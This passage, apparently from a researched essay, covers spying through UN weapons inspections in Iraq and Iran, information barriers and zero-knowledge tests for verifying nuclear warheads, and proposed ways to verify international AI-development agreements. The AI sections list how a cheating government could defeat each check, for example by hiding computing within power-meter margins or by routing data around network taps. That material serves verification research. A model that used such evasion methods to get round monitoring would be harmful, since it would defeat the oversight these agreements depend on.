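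The United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998, with automatic equipment that sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA). Only Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. The NSA supplied only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. UNSCOM had risked its reputation to collect the intercepts, and it could no longer tell whether the United States was passing on everything relevant. Ritter resigned that August and accused the United States of cutting UNSCOM off, though American officials said they had cut off only him.

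### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, but Gellman's *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had also run an operation without UNSCOM's knowledge.

From 1993 UNSCOM used cameras to monitor Iraqi factories and laboratories, eventually at more than 300 sites. Inspectors collected the tapes in person until March 1996, when Iraq agreed to let the cameras send pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the stations hid antennas in them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages concerned ordinary military business, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no use for them.

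American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international inspection. They went ahead because they thought Iraq was unlikely to find out, and because they didn't want their access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. They told neither Ekeus nor Butler, although the CIA reportedly told Duelfer so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere.

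UNSCOM technicians picked up unexplained radio bursts as U-2 planes passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed the coded signals and reported them to Tehran. British intelligence intercepted that report and asked the NSA to explain it, but got no answer.

Ekeus didn't believe the story. He said Iraqi counterintelligence kept taking the relay stations apart and would have found anything that didn't belong there. The objection is fair, but Ekeus was also one of the people the operation would have fooled. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, so the evidence for the antennas is weaker than for the scanners, which the US government confirmed.

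### What officials admitted, and how UNSCOM ended

On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post*, citing people close to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that he had seen convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American efforts to undermine Saddam. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that the UN had "no evidence of any kind" and only rumours, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Some of Annan's advisers admitted that he wanted to push Butler out, which the spokesman also denied. The leak may therefore have had a political purpose, but it could still be true. Butler told reporters that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody", according to a news report reprinted by Global Policy Forum.

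Until that week, American officials had denied using UNSCOM's intelligence for their own purposes. They now confirmed the radio intercepts and said that Washington had kept some material that might help to destabilise Saddam. They called this a bonus from work done for UNSCOM, and one of little value. Officials also conceded to TIME that the equipment installed in 1998 had recorded details of possible bombing targets. They were less forthcoming about the antennas in March. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the operation, and a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

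The inspections had already ended when the newspaper reports appeared. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying and stopped cooperating in October 1998, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors that December, just before American and British air strikes, and they never returned. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia wanted Butler replaced, and France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments, as RFE/RL reported. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body. Ekeus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the Council had dissolved arguably the "most successful inspection regime in disarmament history", and he blamed Britain more than the United States.

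Iraq's complaint that inspectors were spying was partly true, but it was also convenient. UNMOVIC lists seven likely reasons why Iraq hid information from inspectors. One was fear that other countries would use the inspections to gather intelligence, and another was a wish to continue banned missile work. UNMOVIC could not say which reason mattered most.

### What UNSCOM's successor changed

UNMOVIC, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, employed most of its staff directly and forbade them to take instructions from any government. Under its *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), governments could lend it experts at no charge only in special circumstances. Governments could give intelligence only to the chairman, Hans Blix, or to one designated office. Intelligence had to flow "one-way only",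 so UNMOVIC could receive it but not supply it.

UNMOVIC was funded by Iraqi oil sales, and UNSCOM had also received 0.8% of that revenue from 1996. The bigger change was that UNMOVIC's inspectors could do more without outside help. UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment and commercial satellite images, according to its *Observations and Lessons Learned*. It also arranged to give Iraq part of every sample, keep another part, and have at least two laboratories analyse the rest.

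UNMOVIC still depended on the United States for the loan of a U-2 and on another government for help with encryption. It knew that the countries best at codebreaking could probably read its messages, but its priority was to stop Iraq from reading them. An inspectorate working between the United States and China couldn't settle for keeping out weaker codebreakers, because the host and the likely eavesdropper would both be very good at codebreaking.

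Independence also had drawbacks. *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, an undated American government note, criticised the new body for having only one American among its top leaders and warned that Washington might withhold its most sensitive intelligence from an organisation it didn't trust. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking years of experience with them.

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002. In the four months before the American-led invasion, UNMOVIC's inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the Americans who searched after the invasion. The note had predicted that less American influence would make UNMOVIC less effective, but on the central question of whether Iraq had such stockpiles, UNMOVIC's findings turned out to be more accurate than Washington's claims.

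### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

The IAEA already employed international staff, as UNMOVIC later did, but Iran has long accused it of helping spies and saboteurs. In June 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. Iranian state media then claimed the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel had killed.

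Iran has not released evidence that would let outsiders confirm that the IAEA leaked its nuclear scientists' names to Israel. Israel had other ways to learn the names. A 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution publicly listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoun Abbasi, whom Israel killed in June 2025. It is therefore hard for anyone to prove that an IAEA leak led to a particular death, or for the IAEA to prove that none did. Iran also accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext for war by criticising Iran in a report. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that a decision to attack is political and had nothing to do with the report.

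Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law took effect on 2 July and required inspections to be approved by Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but the agreement collapsed within months.

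Despite the suspension, Iran had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged nuclear facilities at least once by February 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month. In June, US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, but Iranian officials denied it, according to Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026).

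By November 2026 the IAEA could confirm very little. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not seen it for almost a year and a half. Satellite pictures showed vehicles at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, but not what they carried. Iran may also have hidden centrifuges, since it could make more than it was known to have installed.

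The IAEA did not know where one of Iran's enrichment plants was. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA has never been inside and doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

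If Iran told the inspectors where the plant was, the location might also reach the people who had bombed its other plants. A government hiding a weapons programme would keep the location secret too, so the IAEA can infer little about Iran's intentions from its silence. Iran said in November that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Anyone with access to IAEA files could presumably try to claim that reward. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, said holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming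 the victim. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty still legally obliges Iran to allow inspections.

### Why inspectors still need intelligence

Inspectors can't search a whole country. Suppose a government has hidden something in one of 20,000 buildings. If inspectors visited 411 of them at random, the number of sites UNMOVIC visited in four months, they would have about a 2% chance of finding it. A good tip could cut the search to a few buildings. Blix told PBS that the best help any country could give was to say where Iraq kept its weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he recalled that his inspectors found a hidden store of documents after an intelligence agency told them where to look.

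The governments most willing to give inspectors tips are usually the host's enemies. In 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. When the IAEA asked to inspect the sites, North Korea accused it of serving the Americans and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium. They would have missed the uranium if they had ignored the tip because it came from Israel, but following it gave Iran another reason to say that they worked for Israel.

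Governments that supply intelligence to inspectors can also mislead them. In remarks published by International Information Programs, an American government information service, Blix said that inspectors needed several sources because they received disinformation as well as information. Governments sent UNMOVIC to look for underground factories and mobile laboratories in Iraq, which took time it could have spent on other questions. A government can even benefit from giving a false tip if inspectors then search a military base it wants to know about.

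An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if it had to look for undeclared data centres. It would probably rely mainly on American intelligence to find hidden sites in China and on Chinese intelligence to find them in the United States, so each host would wonder whether a tip was really about AI.

### Theft from the inspectors

A government can also steal what inspectors know without recruiting any of them. In 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA and demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. The IAEA confirmed that the hackers had taken the information from an old server.

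In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, which Britain blamed on Russia. Russia denied that its officers had been hacking.

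In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had itself collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. A country that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers and move its equipment. The IAEA therefore has to protect its files from the country it is inspecting as well as from that country's enemies.

### Which remedies have been tried?

| Remedy | Where it has been tried | Main weakness |
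|---|---|---|
| International staff | IAEA, UNMOVIC | Staff may still help their own governments |
| One-way flow of intelligence | UNMOVIC | A question to the supplier can reveal what inspectors know |
| Equipment the host approves | Open Skies Treaty | The host may miss a hidden part |
| Joint custody of data | UNMOVIC's divided samples, Open Skies photographs | Each side holds a copy that it could misuse |

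Employing inspectors as international staff makes it harder for a government to give them orders, but a staff member could still be a spy. Inspectors can also reveal information even when intelligence is supposed to flow only to them. UNMOVIC allowed its staff to ask suppliers of intelligence for clarification and to indicate what interested them. If inspectors asked Washington for more pictures of one building, Washington could infer that they had found something there.

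Khrushchev had objected that aerial inspection was spying, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 addressed this by giving the host more control over the flights. The host could examine the aircraft before a flight, send its own people along, or insist that the visitors use one of its planes. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs. The flights continued for almost two decades before the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

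This method would be harder to apply to AI. The host's engineers would have to find any hidden transmitter in a monitoring device, and if Gellman's sources were right, Iraq missed the antennas in the relay stations even though it could take the stations apart. Copying the data for every member would also spread the secrets that inspection was supposed to protect. The two sides could instead lock the data in a room at the host's site that neither could open alone. The IAEA similarly leaves sensitive drawings under seal at a plant.

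None of these remedies protects a host from an enemy that acts on accurate information. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but Iran was still bombed. His proposed AI agency would need a highly international staff and a reputation for neutrality, but those wouldn't have kept Iran's plants safe.

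Two powerful rivals could also do without neutral inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors openly worked for their own governments, and each host could prepare for them as it would for spies. Each government also risked losing its own inspectors' access if it used inspections to spy. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so American intelligence could abuse UNSCOM's access without putting any American access at risk. If the United States hid a transmitter in a Chinese data centre, China could expel the American inspectors and would have an excuse to try the same thing in a data centre in Virginia.

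## How can an inspector check a classified object without seeing it?

Even an honest inspector can learn too much from a nuclear warhead, because the measurements that would prove it genuine also reveal its design. The energies of the gamma rays from its plutonium show which isotopes it contains, and the neutrons the plutonium emits indicate its mass. A beam of neutrons sent through the warhead can produce an image of the parts inside. Covering the warhead, as a host might under managed access, doesn't solve this, because the radiation passes through the cover. An inspector checking how a company trained an AI model could face a similar problem if the best evidence were the model itself.

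American and Russian treaties avoided the problem by limiting deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. A treaty covering warheads in storage would need a way to tell real warheads from fakes, because a country could otherwise hand over fakes for destruction and keep the real ones.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the IAEA could monitor material that the two countries no longer wanted for weapons. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that waiting until the material was in unclassified forms could take decades.

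Normal safeguards would have revealed too much, because under them the IAEA measures all the nuclear properties of the material and takes samples. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so the nuclear-weapon states could not let warhead designs reach the IAEA's international staff. The three partners looked for an instrument that could make unrestricted measurements without picking up anything classified, and found none.

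They chose an information barrier instead, which is equipment that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. The equipment checks "attributes", which are properties with an unclassified threshold. Shea describes the procedure for plutonium in *The Trilateral Initiative*. A gamma-ray detector first checks whether plutonium is present, then whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as there is in American and Russian weapons. A neutron counter helps to work out the total mass. A computer behind the barrier compares each result with its threshold, and the inspector sees only whether the object passed.

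The partners settled for confirming that each object contained enough plutonium of the right kind, so an object could pass without being part of a warhead. They had considered confirming that each object was a particular model of warhead or component, but this would have required a trusted reference for comparison and posed much greater security problems.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that fixed thresholds also let a dishonest host work out how much it can steal. Suppose a component contains 4 kg of plutonium and the threshold is 2 kg. The host could remove almost half the plutonium and the component would still pass. If it did this to 100 components, it would keep nearly 200 kg. A threshold just below 4 kg would prevent this, but it would also reveal to the inspector roughly how much plutonium the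 weapon uses.

### What the inspectors saw

During the initiative, American experts demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation by measuring a classified plutonium item, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*. The mass threshold was only 500 g, a figure the United States could use safely because it had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much.

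Russian scientists built their own system, called AVNG, at the weapons institute in Sarov. They demonstrated it in June 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a shielded room containing a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector, with three lights outside that could show red or green. The scientists tested it on sealed containers of plutonium whose contents both sides knew.

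| Plutonium in the container | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Is plutonium present? | Is the ratio below 0.1? | Is there more than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg | 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg | 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The lights were correct every time, including for an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the testers opened a door during a secret measurement, the system shut itself down.

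The American observers were not allowed near the machine. They sat in a conference room in an open area and, each afternoon, watched videos of that morning's tests. To check that the videos were genuine, they telephoned the operators during the tests and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. These checks made an old recording unlikely, but they could not show what was happening inside the machine.

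### Why the barriers stayed experimental

The Trilateral Initiative ended even though its final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, and the lawyers had almost finished a model agreement. Shea mostly blames politics. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away from the initiative in 2000, and the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors. They declared it a success and left each country to make its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither country did. Shea is not a neutral judge of the project, and the confident final report came out years before anyone demonstrated the Russian machine.

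Britain and Norway tried something similar without real weapons. According to Hoibraten's *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration* (2011), their project was the first on verifying warhead dismantlement between a nuclear-weapon state and a state without nuclear weapons. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector from a state without nuclear weapons. In December 2008 the two teams negotiated what the inspectors could do and visited a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. The inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead, and the teams tested two information barriers they had designed together (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

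Work on the barrier continued until at least 2015. The project ran exercises for students from six countries, including Russia and the United States, to study what makes people trust an inspection. But it was a research project, and no treaty required anyone to inspect individual warheads. Britain also worked on barriers with the United States. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2017) describes one built for a joint exercise in 2011 and tested extensively in 2013 and 2014.

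### Who had the device last?

The host must know that an information barrier leaks no secrets, and the inspector must know that its results are accurate. Neither trusts the other, so each would like to be the last to examine it. An inspector left alone with it could add a hidden transmitter, and a host could rig it to show a green light for an empty box.

The Trilateral Initiative gave the host country the advantage, because each measuring device would have to come from that country and be approved by its security officials. Shea said the IAEA's most challenging task was establishing that such a device could be trusted. The host will also usually refuse to let inspectors open a device after it has measured a secret object, in case the device still holds secret data.

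**Joint design.** If both sides agree on every part and what it does, an unexpected part is easier to notice. American experts helped write the specifications for AVNG and followed its development for years. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that the Russian builders used simple standard modules so that an inspector could more easily compare the machine with its plans.

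AVNG also had an open mode, which displayed the full measurements when the object was unclassified. This mode would have been of little use if the machine could give correct results in open mode and false ones in secret mode. The designers therefore used two computers, one to take the measurements and another that held the mode setting. Data could pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer received no signal showing whether the object was classified. A dishonest programmer might still have written its software to recognise the test containers by their radiation.

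**Random selection.** Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical circuits. Just before the measurement, the inspector picks one at random to use, and later takes the other nine away to dismantle. The host can allow this because those nine have never been near a warhead. If the host has altered one circuit, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine. If the host has altered two or more, at least one of them will always be among the nine. The host could likewise dismantle some randomly chosen circuits to look for hidden transmitters.

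This method works only if dismantling a circuit reveals any alteration. A paper in the proceedings of an INMM workshop for nuclear specialists, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), warns that someone can alter a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, which inspectors could not reliably detect. A saboteur could also make a chip misbehave only at a certain temperature, so that it passed every later test. The paper accepts that the UK-Norway barrier was strong, but expresses doubt that any electronic barrier could convince a truly sceptical host and inspector.

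### A measurement with nothing to hide

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a measurement whose result the inspector can see in full. The measurement is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Marbles can illustrate the principle. A host wants to prove that two cups contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 37, the host secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. Because the inspector already expected 100, she learns only that the cups match.

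In the warhead version, the host presents a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine and another object that is supposed to be identical. A machine sends a beam of neutrons through each of them to a set of detectors on the far side. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with, and they keep their bubbles, so the host can expose them to neutrons beforehand. For each detector,

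bubbles loaded beforehand + bubbles expected from a genuine warhead = agreed total.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles. The host knows that a genuine warhead will let through enough neutrons to make 1,800 bubbles in one detector, so it loads that detector with 3,200. The inspector must not see the detector until after the measurement. If the object is genuine, the inspector will then count about 5,000 bubbles in that detector and in every other one, so the counts form no picture of the warhead.

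The counts vary randomly, with a typical spread equal to the square root of the total, or about 71 for a count of 5,000. If a fake lets through only enough neutrons for 1,500 bubbles, the detector will end up with about 4,700. This shortfall of 300 is more than four times the spread, and a genuine warhead would produce one that large only about once in 90,000 readings. An inspector using hundreds of detectors would still get an occasional false alarm, so both sides would need to agree on when to repeat the test.

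The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host always loaded exactly 3,200 bubbles, only the other 1,800 would vary, and their spread would be about 42. After many measurements, an inspector who noticed a spread of 42 instead of 71 could work out the secret number, 1,800. The host avoids this by letting the preload vary randomly as well. The variance (the square of the spread) is then 3,200 for the preload and 1,800 for the measurement, and the total is 5,000 whatever the warhead looks like.

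Smaller changes are harder to detect. The INMM paper simulated a test object containing about 8 kg of tungsten. A total of 1,000 bubbles per detector was enough to reveal that most of the tungsten had been replaced with lead. To have a 95% chance of noticing that only 7% had been replaced, inspectors might need 32,000 per detector. More bubbles help because the spread grows more slowly than the total, so it falls from 3.2% of the total at 1,000 bubbles to 0.6% at 32,000.

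### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A dishonest host could load the detectors to make a fake match the reference warhead. In the example, the fake produces 1,500 bubbles, so the host would load 3,500 for it and 3,200 for the reference warhead. Both totals would then reach 5,000.

To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which object. Half the time, the pairing is the one the host wanted, and the fake passes. Otherwise, the reference warhead ends up with 5,300 bubbles and the fake with 4,700. If the host loaded both sets for a genuine warhead, the fake would always end up with 4,700.

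The host has to prepare new detectors for each round, so its chance of escaping every time is

(1/2)ʳ, where r is the number of rounds.

An inspector will catch a cheating host about 97% of the time in five rounds. In ten rounds, the host has one chance in 1,024 of escaping detection, so the inspector will catch it 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the inspector always notices a wrong pairing, which requires a high enough total.

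Testing many objects together is faster. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of one reference warhead and nine other objects, all measured in the same round. A cheating host's best strategy is to make all nine fake. There is then a 10% chance that the inspector gives the reference warhead the one set of detectors prepared for it, in which case the host escapes detection. If the inspector also has a 10% chance of overlooking a wrong pairing, the host escapes at most 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). More rounds would lower that figure.

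A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets, because a wrong pairing leaves a pattern in the detectors that shows how the fake differs from the real warhead. In Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, John Finney of University College London called this a "nice twist".

### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using an arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. They put seven detectors behind the cubes, each preloaded so that a matching object would bring its total over ten exposures to 1,191 bubbles. They then tested one matching arrangement and four fakes.

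The researchers combined the seven differences from the expected total into a single score. A matching object should score about 7 on average, and a higher score means a worse match.

| Object behind the hood | Score | Chance that a matching object would score at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Matching arrangement | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Extra steel cube | 133 | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
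| Steel cube missing | 88 | About 1 in 3 quadrillion |
| Aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 17.9 | 1.3% |

Three of the four fakes were obvious. The fourth would fail if the two sides agreed to reject any object whose score had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, but it would pass if they set the limit at 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter test or more measurements to detect such a small change.

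The experiment showed that the preloading works with real detectors, but not that the method can catch a well-made fake warhead, because the researchers used no nuclear material and measured the cubes from only one angle with neutrons of one energy. Other groups have tried different designs. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes scrambling the measurements physically, again without relying on electronics or software to protect them.

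### Mistakes that reveal the warhead

An honest mistake can expose the same secrets as cheating. A panel of specialists at Sandia National Laboratories examined the proposal in 2014, and *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the extreme example of a neutron beam that never comes on. The detectors would then contain only the preload, a negative image of the warhead. If the warhead were slightly out of position, the outlines of its parts might show. An inspector who compared many results could also learn something from an error too small to notice in any one of them.

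The host would therefore like to check the detectors before the inspector sees them, but this would let it hide a bad result. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest photographing the detectors first and leaving the film undeveloped. The host looks at the detectors in private and releases them if they contain no secrets. The inspector then compares them with the photographs to check that the host hasn't changed anything. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing up the detectors before anyone reads their counts, so that the inspector can see that a count is wrong but not which part of the warhead it came from.

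Showing that the equipment can detect a fake is harder. An inspector would want to see a fake fail, because a rigged system might produce the expected total for any object. But when an object fails, the detectors reveal part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues thought that inspectors might bring their own object that should fail, but did not work out how to show the result safely.

### Is the reference warhead real?

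The zero-knowledge method proves only that objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass every round. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects could even be empty containers. They saw no alternative to confirming by some other means that the reference is genuine.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston would take the reference warhead from a deployed missile or other weapon chosen by the inspector, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. A host could still plant some fakes in advance, so the Sandia panel suggested choosing several deployed warheads at random and checking that they match one another. If a tenth of a large missile force carried fakes, the chance that five randomly chosen warheads were all fake would be one in 100,000. The inspector would be much more likely to pick a mixture than five fakes, and a mixture would fail the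 comparison. To have a good chance of fooling the inspector, the host would have to put fakes on most of its missiles, which would leave it far weaker.

Even a genuine reference warhead has to stay under guard, because the method needs it at every later inspection. The host can't let the inspector take it away, and the inspector can't leave it with the host unless seals and surveillance would reveal a substitution. Marleau and colleagues asked whether a zero-knowledge test could instead compare a warhead with the reference as it was years earlier, so that nobody would need to keep it, but they left the question open.

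## Can AI development be checked without exposing the models?

AI inspections could use the same principle as an information barrier. A sealed computer would test the host's secret models and output only whether they followed the rules. The inspector would have difficulty trusting the equipment, however. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company can usually trust the chip designer, but an inspector checking a rival government has to assume that the chip designer, the data centre owner and the AI developer may all be colluding.

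According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector must establish that the declared training runs and other uses of AI happened as the host described, that the models, data and code follow the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large job, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheating host will break whichever of these conditions is hardest to check, so thorough tests of a declared model are of little use if nobody has looked for hidden data centres. The conditions apply only to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, because checking much smaller work would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

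### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in theory cover all four points.

| Layer | What it could detect | What the host reveals | How a host might defeat it | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Code, models and data that differ from the declaration | Logs for confidential analysis, and probably chip designs | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or build one in | Features exist, but are probably not secure enough |
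| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Samples of the traffic, for confidential analysis | Send data by a route that has no tap | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work can't account for | Power use, and records for re-running | Exaggerate the declared work | Needs better methods and trusted computers |
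| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about | Some of its declarations, to its own staff | Use a few loyal people | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Whatever the staff let out | Coach people to lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything that leaves traces | Nothing willingly | Counterintelligence | Already in use |

A network tap copies some of the data passing along a cable. Taps between individual chips would record the most, but those connections can carry around a terabyte a second, and manufacturers would have to redesign them to fit a tap. Taps between servers are easier to install, but the traffic there could still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a random sample. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster did only what its owner declared. *Fingerprinting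 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at its link to the outside world instead. This should need far fewer devices, though it would miss data that stays inside the cluster.

Power meters expose less about a model, but they give weaker evidence of what the chips did. The inspector adds up the computing that the declared jobs should have needed and compares it with what the chips seem to have done. The second figure is hard to estimate because the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the software. If the method had a 5% margin of error, the host of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the full-time work of 5,000. It could hide more by claiming to have repeated a job that it ran only once.

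The layers that depend on people need much less new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 20 people it would be only 18%, and a government running a secret project would pick 20 people it trusted. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will need to know about such a project. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Those meetings could also leak tacit knowledge, so both governments would have to agree on a narrow list of questions.

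A company that protects its computers well enough to keep foreign intelligence agencies from stealing its model weights also makes it harder for those agencies to find out whether it is breaking an agreement.

Baker and colleagues think a determined host could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found most of the specific problems had received little or no work by early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI chips.

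### Physical access instead of new technology

Baker and colleagues treat cameras, satellite pictures and searches for hidden data centres as supplements, because a clever host could get around them. Scher and Thiergart's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gives physical access a bigger role. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the high-tech methods to need years of research, and think that access can often substitute for them. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This would be quicker but would protect secrets less well, since a visitor could learn more than a sealed device would reveal.

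One of the methods they find most promising reveals almost nothing about a model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange very large updates, whereas a chatbot's answers are small. Inspectors could therefore allow 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. If the slow connection carried a billion bits a second, sending a two-terabyte update would take almost four and a half hours, while sending a 1,000-word answer would take a tiny fraction of a second. The limit would weaken if engineers learned to train models with fewer or smaller exchanges, and it would not stop a host from misusing a model it already had.

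### One check from start to finish

Suppose an agreement lets companies train large models as long as the training data contains nothing from a list of dangerous biology papers. A company says it has complied. An inspector could check this by re-running parts of the training, a method that Baker and colleagues discuss. The figures in this example are made up.

While it trains the model, the company saves 2,000 snapshots of the weights, along with the data and code it used between snapshots. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the contents, so the company commits itself to one account of the training without revealing it. If it publishes each fingerprint as the training proceeds, it also has less time to invent a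 false account.

The inspector waits until then to choose 60 of the 2,000 segments at random, because a company that knew the choice in advance could record those 60 honestly and make up the rest.

The company loads the files for the 60 segments into a sealed cluster, a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspector supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The host controls the room, so it can block outside connections and radio signals, supervise the operators and search them as they leave.

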